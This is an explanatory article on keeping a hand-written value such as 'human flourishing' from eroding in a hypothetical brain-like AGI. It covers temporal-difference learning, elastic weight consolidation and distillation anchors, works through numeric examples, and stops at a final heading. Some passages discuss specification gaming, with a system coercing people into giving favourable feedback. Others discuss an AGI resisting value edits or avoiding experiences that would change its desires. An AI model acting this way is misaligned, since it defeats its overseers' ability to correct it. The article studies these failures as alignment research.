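# Protecting one directly set value with continual-learning penalties

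## What is a directly set value, and why would further learning overwrite it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Many such systems contain a value function, or critic, a learned component that scores how good a thought, plan or situation is before any reward arrives. These scores usually come from experience. To create a directly set value, programmers instead find one concept inside the system, such as "human flourishing", and set its score by hand.

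The idea comes from work on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn in the way some researchers think the brain does. It would build a world-model (the learned part that holds concepts and predicts what will happen), use it to plan, and judge the plans with a separate value function. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make such a system safe, calls it "yet-to-be-invented" in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025). In a January 2026 announcement, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he guesses that a superintelligent version is 5 to 25 years away, but allows that it could be sooner or later. Any claim about a directly set value in a brain-like AGI is therefore about a hypothetical design, although some of the components already exist in ordinary reinforcement learning and follow known equations.

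If the system keeps learning from reward after the edit, that learning can undo what the programmers wrote. Continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new things without losing old ones, suggests some partial remedies. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier learning. A distillation anchor penalizes departures from the outputs of a frozen earlier copy of the network. Replay mixes stored examples of the original assignment into later training.

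### World-model learning and desire learning

Byrnes divides the learning of a brain-like AGI into two algorithms that both run as long as the system is running. World-model learning uses sensory input. A person who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gains a belief, but their desires don't change. Desire learning uses reward. A person who finds a new activity very pleasant will want to do it again, while a person who falls into depression may find old pleasures unpleasant and stop wanting them. Desire learning changes valence, Byrnes's word for the snap reaction that a thought is good or bad. In the artificial system, valence is the score that the value function gives a thought.

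A new belief can still alter a decision, since decisions depend on what a plan will lead to as well as on how appealing the result is. But it is desire learning that would overwrite a written value. Byrnes has in mind temporal-difference learning or something close to it. The standard form of that algorithm computes a prediction error, the gap between the value that the system expected and the value that reward supports, and then takes a small step to close the gap:

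prediction error = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + α · prediction error

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) and V(next) are the scores of the present and next thought or situation, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. These two lines don't depend on where V(now) came from, so the formula updates a score that a programmer typed in yesterday the same way as one built up over a thousand experiences.

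### The moon and human flourishing

Byrnes illustrated his 2023 proposal with an example. The person you admire most tells you, at an impressionable moment, that the moon is the best thing there is, and you become a devoted fan. You gaze at it more often. You might collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, and you would oppose anyone who planned to destroy it. On Byrnes's account, this behavior comes from a single change in your brain. The value function now gives a strongly positive score to the concept "the moon", which makes every thought containing that concept more attractive.

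He offers a simple model of why the effect spreads. Thoughts have parts, and the value of a thought is roughly a weighted sum of the values of its parts:

V(thought) = w₁ · V(part 1) + w₂ · V(part 2) + …

The thought of a moon poster on the wall gets its value from "the moon", "poster on a wall" and "white circle on a black background", weighted by which aspect the thinker attends to. Editing the value of one concept therefore also changes the value of plans that nobody had in mind when making the edit. The model needs an addition to handle the villain, because a thought about the moon's destruction also contains the moon and so should be appealing. Byrnes suggests that such a thought has two steps, moon present and then moon absent, and that losing the moon reverses the sign of the thought's value, though he is unsure of the details.

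In the AGI version of this example, human flourishing takes the place of the moon. A system that has learned from a lot of human language will have formed some concept that corresponds to the words "human flourishing". Programmers would look for the matching neural activity, for example by recording what becomes active when a character in a video says the words, and would check that they had not found the concept of a person saying these words in a video instead. They would then set the concept's value extremely high, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. They would have to do this after the system had learned the concept but before it was able and inclined to resist the edit.

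Byrnes considered the plan the least bad he could think of, and he has become more pessimistic since, largely because a concept like human flourishing is a bundle of associations that shifts as the system learns. John Wentworth had proposed a related method in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Engineers would find the system's internal concept for the intended goal and the general-purpose search process it uses to solve problems, then rewire the search to aim at the concept. Wentworth expected that they would have to repeat this regularly during training, and he doubted that the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

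### Why reward would disagree with the written value

If reward happened to support the written number, desire learning would leave it alone. There are two reasons to expect otherwise, and the one Byrnes stresses is that reward functions contain mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, a capable system can score higher by forcing people to give good feedback. Researchers call this specification gaming. Desire learning promotes it by matching the system's desires ever more closely to the reward function, errors included. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes this tendency with the phrase "The river wants to flow into the sea". A high value on human flourishing is written in so that it will count against the plan to coerce people. But where coercion earns more reward than the alternatives, reward pushes that value down.

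The directly set value is likely to disagree with the reward function even if the reward function has no mistakes, because programmers set the value very high so that the concept will dominate everything else the system values. Rewards from ordinary events will rarely justify a value that high. For example, a reward function thoroughly friendly to human flourishing might support a value of 3, and a set value of 10 would then drift down to 3.

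The highlights of the 2026 revision of Byrnes's series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", given in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, include no change to the direct-value plan, and one of the additions makes the problem look somewhat worse. Byrnes writes that programmers can choose the "childhood environment" of a brain-like AGI, but that sooner or later it will act and learn in the real world. After long enough, he argues, its habits of thought will depend on its reward function and on what the real world is like, and hardly at all on its upbringing. He is writing about training environments, but a value that programmers write once, early on, and then leave to ordinary desire learning seems to be in much the same position as a childhood lesson.

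### Stopping, patching and the ground between

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two options for the period after the edit. The programmers could switch desire learning off altogether, or they could patch it so that the desire for human flourishing can never fade and no other desire can become comparably strong. Byrnes thinks the second option is more realistic. World-model learning has to continue in either case, because he does not believe an AGI could get anything important done without it.

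Switching off desire learning makes a system less competent, though it is hard to say by how much. A system that plans explicitly needs no desire for recharging its battery as such, because it can work out that a charged battery will eventually serve human flourishing. But real agents cannot reason everything through from the beginning each time. In the 2023 proposal, Byrnes therefore wanted useful steps to acquire some positive value of their own from the goals they serve, as a kind of cache filled by desire learning. By 2025 he thought that limiting desire learning might reduce competence only modestly, since the system could rely on planning for much of what it does, and that any desires it did need to learn could stay too weak to override the important ones.

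It is hard to lock the score for human flourishing at 10 while the rest of the value function keeps learning. A programmer could do this if the value function were a table with one row per concept, but Byrnes expects desires to sit in an inscrutable learned data structure. In a neural network, the many weights that produce one concept's score also produce the scores of other concepts. To hold one score exactly still by freezing weights, the programmers would have to freeze every weight that contributes to it, which would also stop much of the remaining value function from learning.

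Soft protections accept some movement in exchange for continued learning. In outline, training minimizes a sum:

total loss = ordinary value-learning loss + λ · (drift of what is protected)

When λ is zero, the value function learns freely, and as λ approaches infinity, the protected part freezes. In between, the written value can change, but drift adds to the loss, so where the value settles depends on the strength of the contrary reward. Replay reaches a similar compromise by adding training examples instead of an explicit drift penalty. These methods address only the part of Byrnes's patch that keeps the written value from fading. They don't limit other desires, so a penalty that holds human flourishing at 10 doesn't stop another desire from growing to 50.

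Regularization is the general name for training methods that keep a model from fitting its data too closely. Byrnes argues that the usual kinds, such as weight decay and dropout, will not solve specification gaming. Those methods help when the right answer is simpler than the wrong ones, so that a model finds it early and spoils it later. Byrnes doubts that good desires are simpler in this sense. "Don't be misleading" is probably no simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes, and he suspects that a system would learn the bad version first. His argument has less force against a penalty on drift from a written value, because that penalty favors a particular setting that programmers chose, whether or not it is simple.

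He also distinguishes his aim, which is to restrain changes in desire, from that of the penalties that language model developers use to keep a model's behavior close to what people have approved. His example of a desire is a wish to visit Paris, which someone can have for years without it affecting anything they do. A soft protection for a written value would have to act on the value function itself and leave the system free to find new ways of acting.

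Desires can also be updated selectively without penalties. Byrnes conjectures that human compassion depends on the brain training its internal detector of other people only while there is direct sensory evidence of a person. At other times the detector keeps working, but its learning rate is zero. This would explain why people who cheat an absent friend and get away with it mostly keep their concern for friends. If the conjecture is right, evolution produced a workable compromise between free learning and freezing by restricting when the detector learns rather than penalizing changes to it.

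### Spillover and direct contradiction

A written value can change for two quite different reasons, and the difference decides how much help continual-learning methods can be.

Spillover is a change in one concept's value caused by learning about another. Suppose the value function scores each concept by multiplying its features by shared weights and adding up the results. "Human flourishing" and "crowded hospital" share some features, such as the presence of people and of people caring for each other. Suppose each concept's feature vector has length 1 and the overlap between the two vectors (their dot product) is 0.3. Human flourishing starts with a value of 10 and the hospital with a value of 3, but the system learns from experience that −2 is more accurate for the hospital. Each update moves the shared weights along the hospital's features, so the value of human flourishing changes by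 0.3 times as much as the hospital's. By the time the hospital's value has fallen by 5, the value of human flourishing has fallen by 1.5, to 8.5, even though no reward had anything to do with flourishing.

In its severe form, this is called catastrophic forgetting. A network trained on one task and then on another loses much of its skill at the first, because the new training changes the weights that skill depended on. Continual-learning methods exist mainly to prevent this. They are built on the assumption that the old and new lessons are both correct, and they search for weights that satisfy both. Such weights exist in the hospital example because the two feature vectors point in different directions. Some setting gives exactly 10 for flourishing and exactly −2 for the hospital, and a method can steer learning toward it by discouraging movement in the direction that matters for flourishing.

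A direct contradiction occurs when reward supports a different value from the one the programmers set for the same thought. For example, the programmers set the value of the thought of human flourishing to 10, but reward supports −2. No setting of the weights gives both numbers, however large the network is. A protection can only settle on a value between them, or keep the value at 10 and let the prediction error persist.

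The additive model shows how the two can mix. Suppose the thought "open a free clinic and pay for it out of my own budget" gives equal weights of one half to human flourishing, valued at 10, and to paying, valued at −2. The thought scores 4, but reward supports only 1. Ordinary learning divides the error evenly, and after enough repetitions both values have dropped by 3, to 7 and −5. Leaving flourishing at 10 and lowering paying to −8 gives the same total, so a protection can keep the directly set value intact while the system learns the correct value of the plan. This is not possible when the thought of flourishing occurs alone and reward falls short of its value, because no other part can absorb the error.

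### An unprotected value in numbers

A small calculation, with numbers picked only for convenience, shows what direct contradiction does when nothing opposes it. The written value is 10, reward consistently supports −2, the learning rate is 0.01, and one update in ten involves the concept. Leave spillover aside. Each relevant update is then

V ← V + 0.01 · (−2 − V)

and removes 1% of the remaining gap. Since only one update in ten is relevant, the gap shrinks by about 0.1% per update on average. It starts at 12, and after n updates it is close to 12 · e^(−n/1000). It halves in 1000 · ln 2, or about 693 updates, by which time the value is 4. The value crosses zero when the gap is down to 2, after 1000 · ln 6, or about 1,792 updates. From then on the system counts human flourishing as mildly bad.

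An obvious precaution is to slow desire learning down. The table compares the original learning rate with one a hundred times smaller.

| Updates | Value at learning rate 0.01 | Value at learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 693 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| 1,792 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| 5,000 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 69,300 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| 179,200 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 500,000 | −2.0 | −1.9 |

At the slower rate, the written value takes a hundred times as long to cross zero. That could be enough for a system with a short working life, but Byrnes is concerned with AGIs that learn in the real world for years, and the value ends at −2 in both columns. It would also stop determining the system's choices well before it reached zero. At the original rate, a competing concept with a steady value of 5 overtakes it after about 539 updates.

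How often the concept comes up matters as much as the learning rate. A system that cares intensely about human flourishing will presumably think about it often, and if half of all updates involved the concept, the value would cross zero after about 358 updates instead of 1,792. But an AGI that understood its own learning might instead avoid experiences that would weaken its present desires, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. He considers this a strong but not inevitable default for systems with long-range goals. Avoidance would slow the erosion, but would prevent it only if the system never encountered the contrary reward.

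The programmers could also reset the value periodically. If they reset it to 10 after every 100 updates, it would never fall below about 8.9. But each time they would have to find the concept again in a world-model that has kept changing. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* also warns that a developer who keeps pausing an AGI to reanalyze it may lose to a less careful competitor who lets it run at full speed.

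The update rule stops changing the value when −2 − V equals zero, so the value settles at −2 regardless of the learning rate or how often updates occur. Changing that resting point requires another term in the rule, one that pulls the value back toward 10 whenever it drifts away.

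## How would elastic weight consolidation protect one value?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing the network's weights, so it would protect the value only indirectly. After a network has learned something, the method stores a copy of every weight and an estimate of how much each one matters. In later training, the penalty for moving a weight away from its stored setting grows with the weight's importance, so unimportant weights can still change almost freely. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind developed EWC for networks that learn one task after another (*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, 2016). A value that programmers set directly is not a task, so EWC would need some changes before it could protect a value such as "human flourishing".

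### From Bayes' rule to a spring on each weight

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights. Write θ for all the weights together and D for the data. Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D) = log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(D)

The term log p(D | θ) is the loss with its sign reversed, so weights that fit the data well are more probable. Now divide the data into two independent parts, D_A for a task that the network learns first and D_B for one that it learns second. The rule becomes

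log p(θ | D) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term contains everything that task A contributes. It is the posterior after task A, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data. A network that kept this whole distribution could discard the data from task A without losing any information.

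Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian, using the Laplace approximation. Training on task A ends at weights θ*, which they take to be a peak of the posterior. The slope at a peak is zero, so for small moves away from θ* the curvature determines how fast the probability falls. A Gaussian centered on θ* with the same curvature is therefore a reasonable local substitute. Its logarithm is a constant minus a quadratic function of the distance from θ*.

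The curvature comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to a small change in a weight. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, spells out the definition for a single weight:

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)², with the derivative taken at θ*

The average runs over inputs x from the old task and over outputs y drawn from the network's own predictions. Near a minimum of the loss, F_i equals the second derivative, but computing it takes only first derivatives. It is also never negative, so no spring can push a weight away from its anchor. The complete Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights as well, which for a network with a million weights means a trillion numbers. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. Reversing the signs then turns the search for the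 most probable weights into the minimization of

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where L_B is the loss on task B alone. The Bayesian argument has no free λ in it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues put one in to set how much the old task counts against the new one.

### Permuted digits and Atari games

The original experiments began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied one random rearrangement of the pixels to every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. They trained a fully connected network on each task for a fixed time and did not use its data again. With ordinary training, the network began forgetting the first task as soon as training on the second started. An equally strong penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second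 task. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and retained the first, which suggests that scaling the penalty by each weight's estimated importance made the difference. Other regularization methods had previously worked reasonably well on at most two permutations. EWC handled a much longer sequence, and its error rate rose only modestly.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on permuted and rotated digits in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found that the networks learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

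The Atari experiments are closer to the case of a written value, because the agents were deep Q-networks, which learn to predict the value of each possible action. Each agent played a set of ten games, drawn from 19 that a network could play at human level when trained on that game alone. The games came in random order, and the agent sometimes returned to earlier ones. Each game added at most 1 to the total score, for play at human level or better, so the maximum was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, agents learned to play several games, but they did not match ten separate networks. These results are averages over ten sets of games, with four random seeds each.

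Other features of these experiments helped EWC preserve what the agent had learned. The agent also had a module for recognizing which game was on the screen, a separate short-term replay memory for each game, and a few parameters in each layer that belonged to one game only. The penalty for a game switched on only after 20 million frames of practice. The games also didn't contradict each other, since nothing that happened in Space Invaders made the learned values for Breakout wrong. The experiments therefore tested whether EWC protects a value from the side effects of learning other games, but not whether it protects a value that the agent's rewards contradict.

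Kirkpatrick and colleagues modeled EWC on synaptic consolidation, a process by which the brain is thought to make important synapses less changeable. When a mouse learns a new skill, some of its synapses strengthen and their dendritic spines grow. The enlarged spines persist while the mouse learns other things, and it can still perform the skill months later. If experimenters selectively erase those spines, the skill disappears. EWC likewise stores each artificial synapse's old setting and importance along with its current strength. DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* presents the results as further support for the theory that consolidation is key to memory. That support is indirect, because an algorithm can work well in software even if the brain uses nothing like it.

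### A probe set in place of a first task

A written value lacks what this derivation requires. The programmers did not teach the value with examples, so there is no D_A and no training loss that the edited weights minimize. The only loss available comes from reward, and the edited weights are not at a minimum of that loss if reward supports −2 and the programmers wrote 10. Programmers could still compute Fisher information from the system's ordinary experience, but it would show which weights matter for the system's values in general, so "human flourishing" would be protected according to how often it came up in that experience.

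The missing pieces can be built by hand. The programmers first collect a probe set, consisting of recorded patterns of activity in which the concept is active. Some might come from the system reading about people whose lives are going well, and others from it making plans to help them. The programmers then give each probe x a loss,

ℓ(x) = (V(x) − v*)²

where V(x) is the score that the value function gives the probe and v* is the written value, here 10. If the edit worked, this loss is zero on every probe. It can't go any lower, so the edited weights are now an optimum of something and can serve as θ*. In Bayesian terms, the programmers are pretending that the system has observed a value of 10 on each probe, and λ sets how much these invented observations count against real reward.

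It remains to compute the importance of each weight, and the most common shortcut fails here. Many implementations of EWC square the gradient of the loss on the old examples. For a probe, that gradient is

∂ℓ/∂θ_i = 2 · (V(x) − v*) · ∂V(x)/∂θ_i

Immediately after the edit V(x) equals v*, so the gradient is zero for every weight, and so is every importance. All the springs have zero stiffness, and multiplying them by a larger λ does not help. The loss does have curvature at this point, however. Its second derivative is 2 · (∂V(x)/∂θ_i)², which is large for any weight that has a strong effect on the score. The solution is to use the gradient of the value instead of the gradient of the loss:

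F_i = average over the probes of (∂V(x)/∂θ_i)²

with the factor of 2 absorbed into λ. The definition of Fisher information gives the same formula if V(x) is the center of a Gaussian prediction with a variance of 1. Outputs drawn from that prediction scatter around V(x), so the errors in the average do not vanish even when V(x) is exactly right.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, derives this kind of penalty without a Bayesian argument. He starts by asking what later training should preserve. For any differentiable number that a network computes, he penalizes the squared change in that number, approximating the change to first order. This gives a quadratic penalty built from products of the number's gradients. The common form of EWC uses the loss on an old example as the number, while protecting a written value requires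 using V(x) on a probe.

### Vanishing importance and its repairs

Ordinary classifiers have a milder version of the zero-stiffness problem. If a classifier gives the correct answer a probability of p, the gradient of its loss with respect to that answer's score is p − 1. Because EWC squares this gradient, an example the classifier gets right with 99% confidence counts 2,500 times less toward importance than one at 50%, although later training can ruin either. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, call this gradient vanishing and correct it by reversing the sign of all the class scores while they compute importance, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient, as a confident mistake would. In one of their tests, a network learned 50 classes of images and then 50 more in ten steps. Its final accuracy across all 100 classes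 was 5.76% with standard EWC and 58.94% with the correction.

Wiest's more general repair divides each old example's contribution by the squared size of its error gradient, so well-fitted examples count about as much as poorly fitted ones. With settings chosen on separate validation data, this raised accuracy on an image benchmark from 64.16% to 66.16% but made no clear difference on a language benchmark. In a looser comparison on the same image benchmark, Liu and Chang's correction did slightly worse than plain EWC. The gain from repairing EWC evidently depends a good deal on the network and the tasks. One likely reason is that when all the importances are too small, a larger λ can compensate, leaving only their relative sizes wrong.

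Neither repair works unmodified for a written value. Liu and Chang's needs competing class scores, which a value function does not produce. Wiest's divides zero by zero when the fit is exact, and his implementation then assigns the example no importance. If the edit is slightly imperfect, standard EWC protects the probes in the wrong order, since a probe that scores 9 gets a hundred times the weight of an otherwise similar one that scores 9.9. Taking the gradient of V avoids these problems.

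Even with the right formula, EWC's performance depends on how the Fisher information is computed. Van de Ven compared five methods that researchers use, often without saying which one they chose. On a sequence of five image tasks, exact computation gave a final accuracy of 84.91%, and exact computation on only 500 old examples gave 84.57%. Three approximations that need less computation gave between 83.28% and 83.77%, compared with 69.53% for no protection. To reduce computation, he recommends using fewer examples and computing each one exactly. This suits a probe set, which is already small.

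Popular software libraries use one of the less compute-intensive methods, which adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. On a probe set this could be a serious mistake. If raising a weight increases one probe's score by 1 and lowers another's by 1, the gradients sum to zero and the weight looks unimportant, even though changing it would affect both scores. Van de Ven also found that the best λ differed by orders of magnitude between methods, so programmers could not safely copy λ from an earlier project.

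EWC can also replace the Fisher information with squared gradients that the optimizer has already accumulated during training. In *Fishers for Free* (2025), this shortcut worked slightly better than using the Fisher information. But it also loses its appeal after a direct edit, because the stored gradients would describe what the system had earlier learned from reward, not the value that the programmers had just written.

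Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), has a related difficulty. It measures importance during training by adding up how much each weight's movement reduced the loss. If the programmers write the value in one step, there is no training path to measure. If they write it gradually by training on the probes, the method assigns importance only to the weights that moved. Suppose the concept had a value of 3 before the edit and the edit added 7 by changing a few weights. The method would assign no importance to the unchanged weights that produced the original 3, even though the value of 10 depends on them too.

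Memory Aware Synapses, another relative of EWC, fits better because it measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight. Liu and Chang's criticism that it protects weights affecting irrelevant class scores doesn't apply to a value function with a single output. For such a function, the method averages the magnitude of ∂V/∂θ_i, whereas the probe formula averages its square.

### What the diagonal misses

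Keeping only one importance per weight ignores how the weights interact. Suppose a probe activates two weights equally, so V(x) = θ₁ + θ₂. Both gradients are 1, so all four entries of the full matrix are 1 and the penalty is (λ/2) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂)², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the shifts in the two weights. The diagonal version is (λ/2) · (Δ₁² + Δ₂²).

| Shift in the two weights | Change in the value | Penalty with the full matrix | Penalty with the diagonal |
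|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | 0 | 0 | λ |
| (+1, +1) | +2 | 2λ | λ |

With the diagonal alone, the penalty is the same for a shift that leaves the value unchanged as for one that changes it by 2. The problem grows with the number of weights. If a value depends equally on 1,000 weights, moving each by a thousandth can lower the value by 1. The penalty for this is λ/2 with the full matrix, but only a thousandth of that with the diagonal. Ordinary learning spreads its changes this way because it moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. The programmers could make λ a thousand times larger, but that would also multiply the penalty on harmless rearrangements of the same weights by a thousand, and other concepts might need those rearrangements.

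The full matrix can completely prevent the spillover from the crowded hospital to human flourishing. It penalizes only movement along flourishing's features, so the hospital's value can still fall through movement at right angles to them. With the diagonal, the result depends on which weights the two concepts use. If flourishing draws equally on all the weights, the penalty is equally strong for each, and flourishing still loses 0.3 for each 1 that the hospital loses. A large λ then protects flourishing only by stopping the system from learning about hospitals. If the hospital has a feature that flourishing lacks, the weight for that feature has no penalty, and the system can learn by changing that weight instead.

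Programmers usually accept the diagonal to save storage, but this is mostly unnecessary when there is only one value to protect. With 100 probes and a billion weights, they can store one gradient vector per probe, which takes 100 billion numbers, while the full matrix would take a billion billion. Multiplying a probe's stored gradient by the current shift in the weights estimates how far that probe's value has moved, and the penalty is λ/2 times the average square of these estimates. This equals the penalty from the full matrix, but the matrix never has to be stored. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a related idea to diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, by replacing the diagonal with a matrix built from a single vector.

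A more basic weakness is that a gradient describes only the immediate neighborhood of θ*. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this when they added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on the game Breakout. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the importance estimates carried some information. But noise confined to weights that were completely irrelevant according to the Fisher information hurt the agent's score just as much as the noise that mostly spared the important weights, when it should have done no damage. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. For a written value, a weight could have no effect on any of the probes and still matter for some other thought about human flourishing.

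The neighborhood problem affects the full matrix too. Suppose the value is the product of two weights, as it can be in a two-layer network, and that the weights are 2 and 5 after the edit. The gradients are then 5 for the first weight and 2 for the second. If the first weight rises to 4 and the second falls to 0, the estimated change in the value is 5 · 2 − 2 · 5 = 0, so the full matrix gives no penalty, even though the value has dropped from 10 to 0. The diagonal gives a penalty of 100λ for the same change. Its extra penalty is unnecessary near θ*, but farther away it provides some crude protection that the full matrix lacks.

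### Letting old importance fade

The original form of EWC keeps a separate anchor and set of importances for every task, so its storage grows with each new one. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, proposed a version called online EWC that keeps one of each. After every task it updates the importances by

F_total ← γ · F_total + F_new

where γ is a number below 1 (unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning). It also moves the anchor to the latest weights, following a suggestion in Ferenc Huszár's *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017). On a sequence of 50 handwritten alphabets, online EWC retained the first alphabet about as well as the original method did. It needed 446,000 stored parameters, compared with 11.1 million for the original.

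Schwarz and colleagues wanted old importance to fade, because a network of fixed size needs room for new learning. In the alphabet experiment γ was 0.95, so by the fiftieth alphabet the importances from the first had faded to about 8% of their original strength. This does little harm when the system returns to old tasks from time to time and renews their importance. But programmers set a written value only once, and ordinary experience never teaches it again, so its importance would not be renewed. Online EWC would treat it like the oldest task and protect it least. Because the anchor moves, any drift that had already happened would also become part of the new reference.

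The programmers could avoid this by giving the written value its own penalty, with γ equal to 1 and a fixed anchor, and using online EWC for everything else. They would have to choose the penalties' relative strengths carefully. Schwarz and colleagues rescale each task's Fisher information to a common size, because otherwise tasks on which the agent acts more predictably get more protection without good reason. The squared gradients of a value are in different units from the Fisher information of these tasks, so without rescaling, the value's penalty could be far stronger or far weaker than the others.

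Keeping the probe set would also let programmers measure V(x) and its gradient again at the current weights and build the next penalty from the fresh measurements. Strictly, all the old importances should be recomputed whenever the weights move. Schwarz and colleagues consider that infeasible for a long series of tasks, but it would take little compute for a few hundred probes. In the example with the two multiplied weights, remeasuring would reveal the fall in the value long before it reached zero. The target has to stay at 10, because resetting it to the probes' current scores would also protect any drift.

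## How would a distillation anchor protect it?

A distillation anchor penalizes changes in the value function's scores, not in its weights. Programmers keep a frozen copy of the network from just after the edit. During later training, they give the copy and the current network the same thoughts, and the loss grows with the difference between their scores. The name comes from knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). An anchor's teacher is an earlier version of the student, and *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this "self-distillation", a term it also uses when the teacher is the same model or the same model with a different input.

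### Learning without Forgetting

The idea entered continual learning through image classifiers. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach a trained network a new task without using its original images, which might be proprietary or too cumbersome to keep. They first ran the new images through the old network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old labels, even if none of those labels fitted. Then they trained the network to label the new images correctly while still producing the recorded probabilities:

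total loss = loss on the new labels + λ · (mismatch with the recorded probabilities)

They set λ to 1 in most experiments. Their measure of mismatch gave extra weight to unlikely labels, but simpler measures, including the squared difference, worked almost as well.

Whether this preserved the old skill depended on how much the new images resembled the old ones. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on its original task. Joint training, which keeps using the original images and labels, gives roughly the best result one could expect.

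| Original task → new task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects → similar objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scenes → bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Objects → handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

A network's outputs on pictures of handwritten digits carry very little information about how it recognizes dogs, so holding those outputs steady does little to protect that skill. An anchor that used only the system's current experience would have the same weakness whenever that experience was unrelated to human flourishing. A probe set avoids this by supplying the relevant thoughts whatever the system is doing. Li and Hoiem similarly suggested, as future work, storing a set of unlabeled images to represent the earlier tasks.

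They also tried penalizing changes in the weights, but penalizing changes in the output gave better combinations of old and new accuracy. They attribute this to many small weight changes adding up to a large change in the output. However, their weight penalty treated all weights alike, so the comparison doesn't show that an output penalty would beat EWC.

### The penalty for one value

For a single written value, the penalty is

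μ · average over the probes of (V_now(x) − V_ref(x))²

where V_now(x) is the current score of probe x, V_ref(x) is its reference score, and μ sets the strength. If the edit worked perfectly, V_ref(x) is 10 for every probe. The programmers don't need to estimate any importances, so the zero-stiffness problem of EWC doesn't arise. The anchor exerts no pull immediately after the edit, but the pull grows as soon as a score drifts.

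The weights can change in any way that keeps the probe scores the same. In the earlier example, the value is the product of two weights, which the edit set to 2 and 5. The table compares the penalties for two later settings of these weights.

| Weights after more learning | Value | EWC with the diagonal | EWC with the full matrix | Distillation anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2.5 | 10 | 62.5λ | 12.5λ | 0 |
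| 4 and 0 | 0 | 100λ | 0 | 100μ |

In the first row the value is intact, and only the anchor leaves the change unpenalized. The second row is the loss that the full-matrix penalty failed to penalize earlier. The anchor penalizes this loss because it recomputes the value instead of predicting it from old gradients. For very small movements the prediction is accurate, and the anchor equals the full-matrix penalty with μ = λ/2.

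The anchor also deals well with spillover from the crowded hospital. In that simple model, the ordinary loss and the penalty are both zero at the weights that suit the two concepts, so training ends there for any positive μ. Flourishing may dip during training, and it recovers more slowly when μ is small.

Because of this freedom, the anchor protects thoughts outside the probe set only where they share weights with the probes. EWC restrains an important weight no matter which thought is changing it, so it gives some incidental protection to thoughts that nobody probed. The anchor also adds computation to every training step, because the current network has to score a sample of probes. If the probes are fixed, the reference scores need to be computed only once.

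### Probing the concept alone or inside plans

The simplest probe is the thought of human flourishing by itself. If the value of a thought is a weighted sum of the values of its parts, this one probe is enough, because keeping the concept's value at 10 also preserves its contribution to every plan. But a neural network can depart from that sum. For example, it could learn to value flourishing at 10 in isolation but subtract 8 whenever the concept appears in a plan that costs money, and this probe would not detect the change.

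Programmers could instead probe whole plans, such as the self-funded free clinic. Lowering the value of paying from −2 to −8 corrected that plan's score from 4 to 1, but an anchor on the total would penalize this correction by 9μ. The anchor would protect the clinic's old score, including any mistake the system had made about money.

A third possibility is to probe each plan twice, with and without the concept, and anchor the difference between the two results. The version without the concept could replace flourishing with a neutral concept worth 0.

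| Value of paying | Plan with flourishing | Plan without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| −8 | 1 | −4 | 5 |

The difference stays at 5, so the system can learn the true cost of the clinic with no penalty, while a learned discount on flourishing inside costly plans would immediately shrink the difference. Making the pairs is difficult because the programmers would need to remove one concept from a recorded thought and leave the rest unchanged, which may be harder than finding the concept. A mixed probe set seems sensible, using the bare concept to fix the size of the value and paired plans to check that the value still counts.

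### How much of the old system to copy

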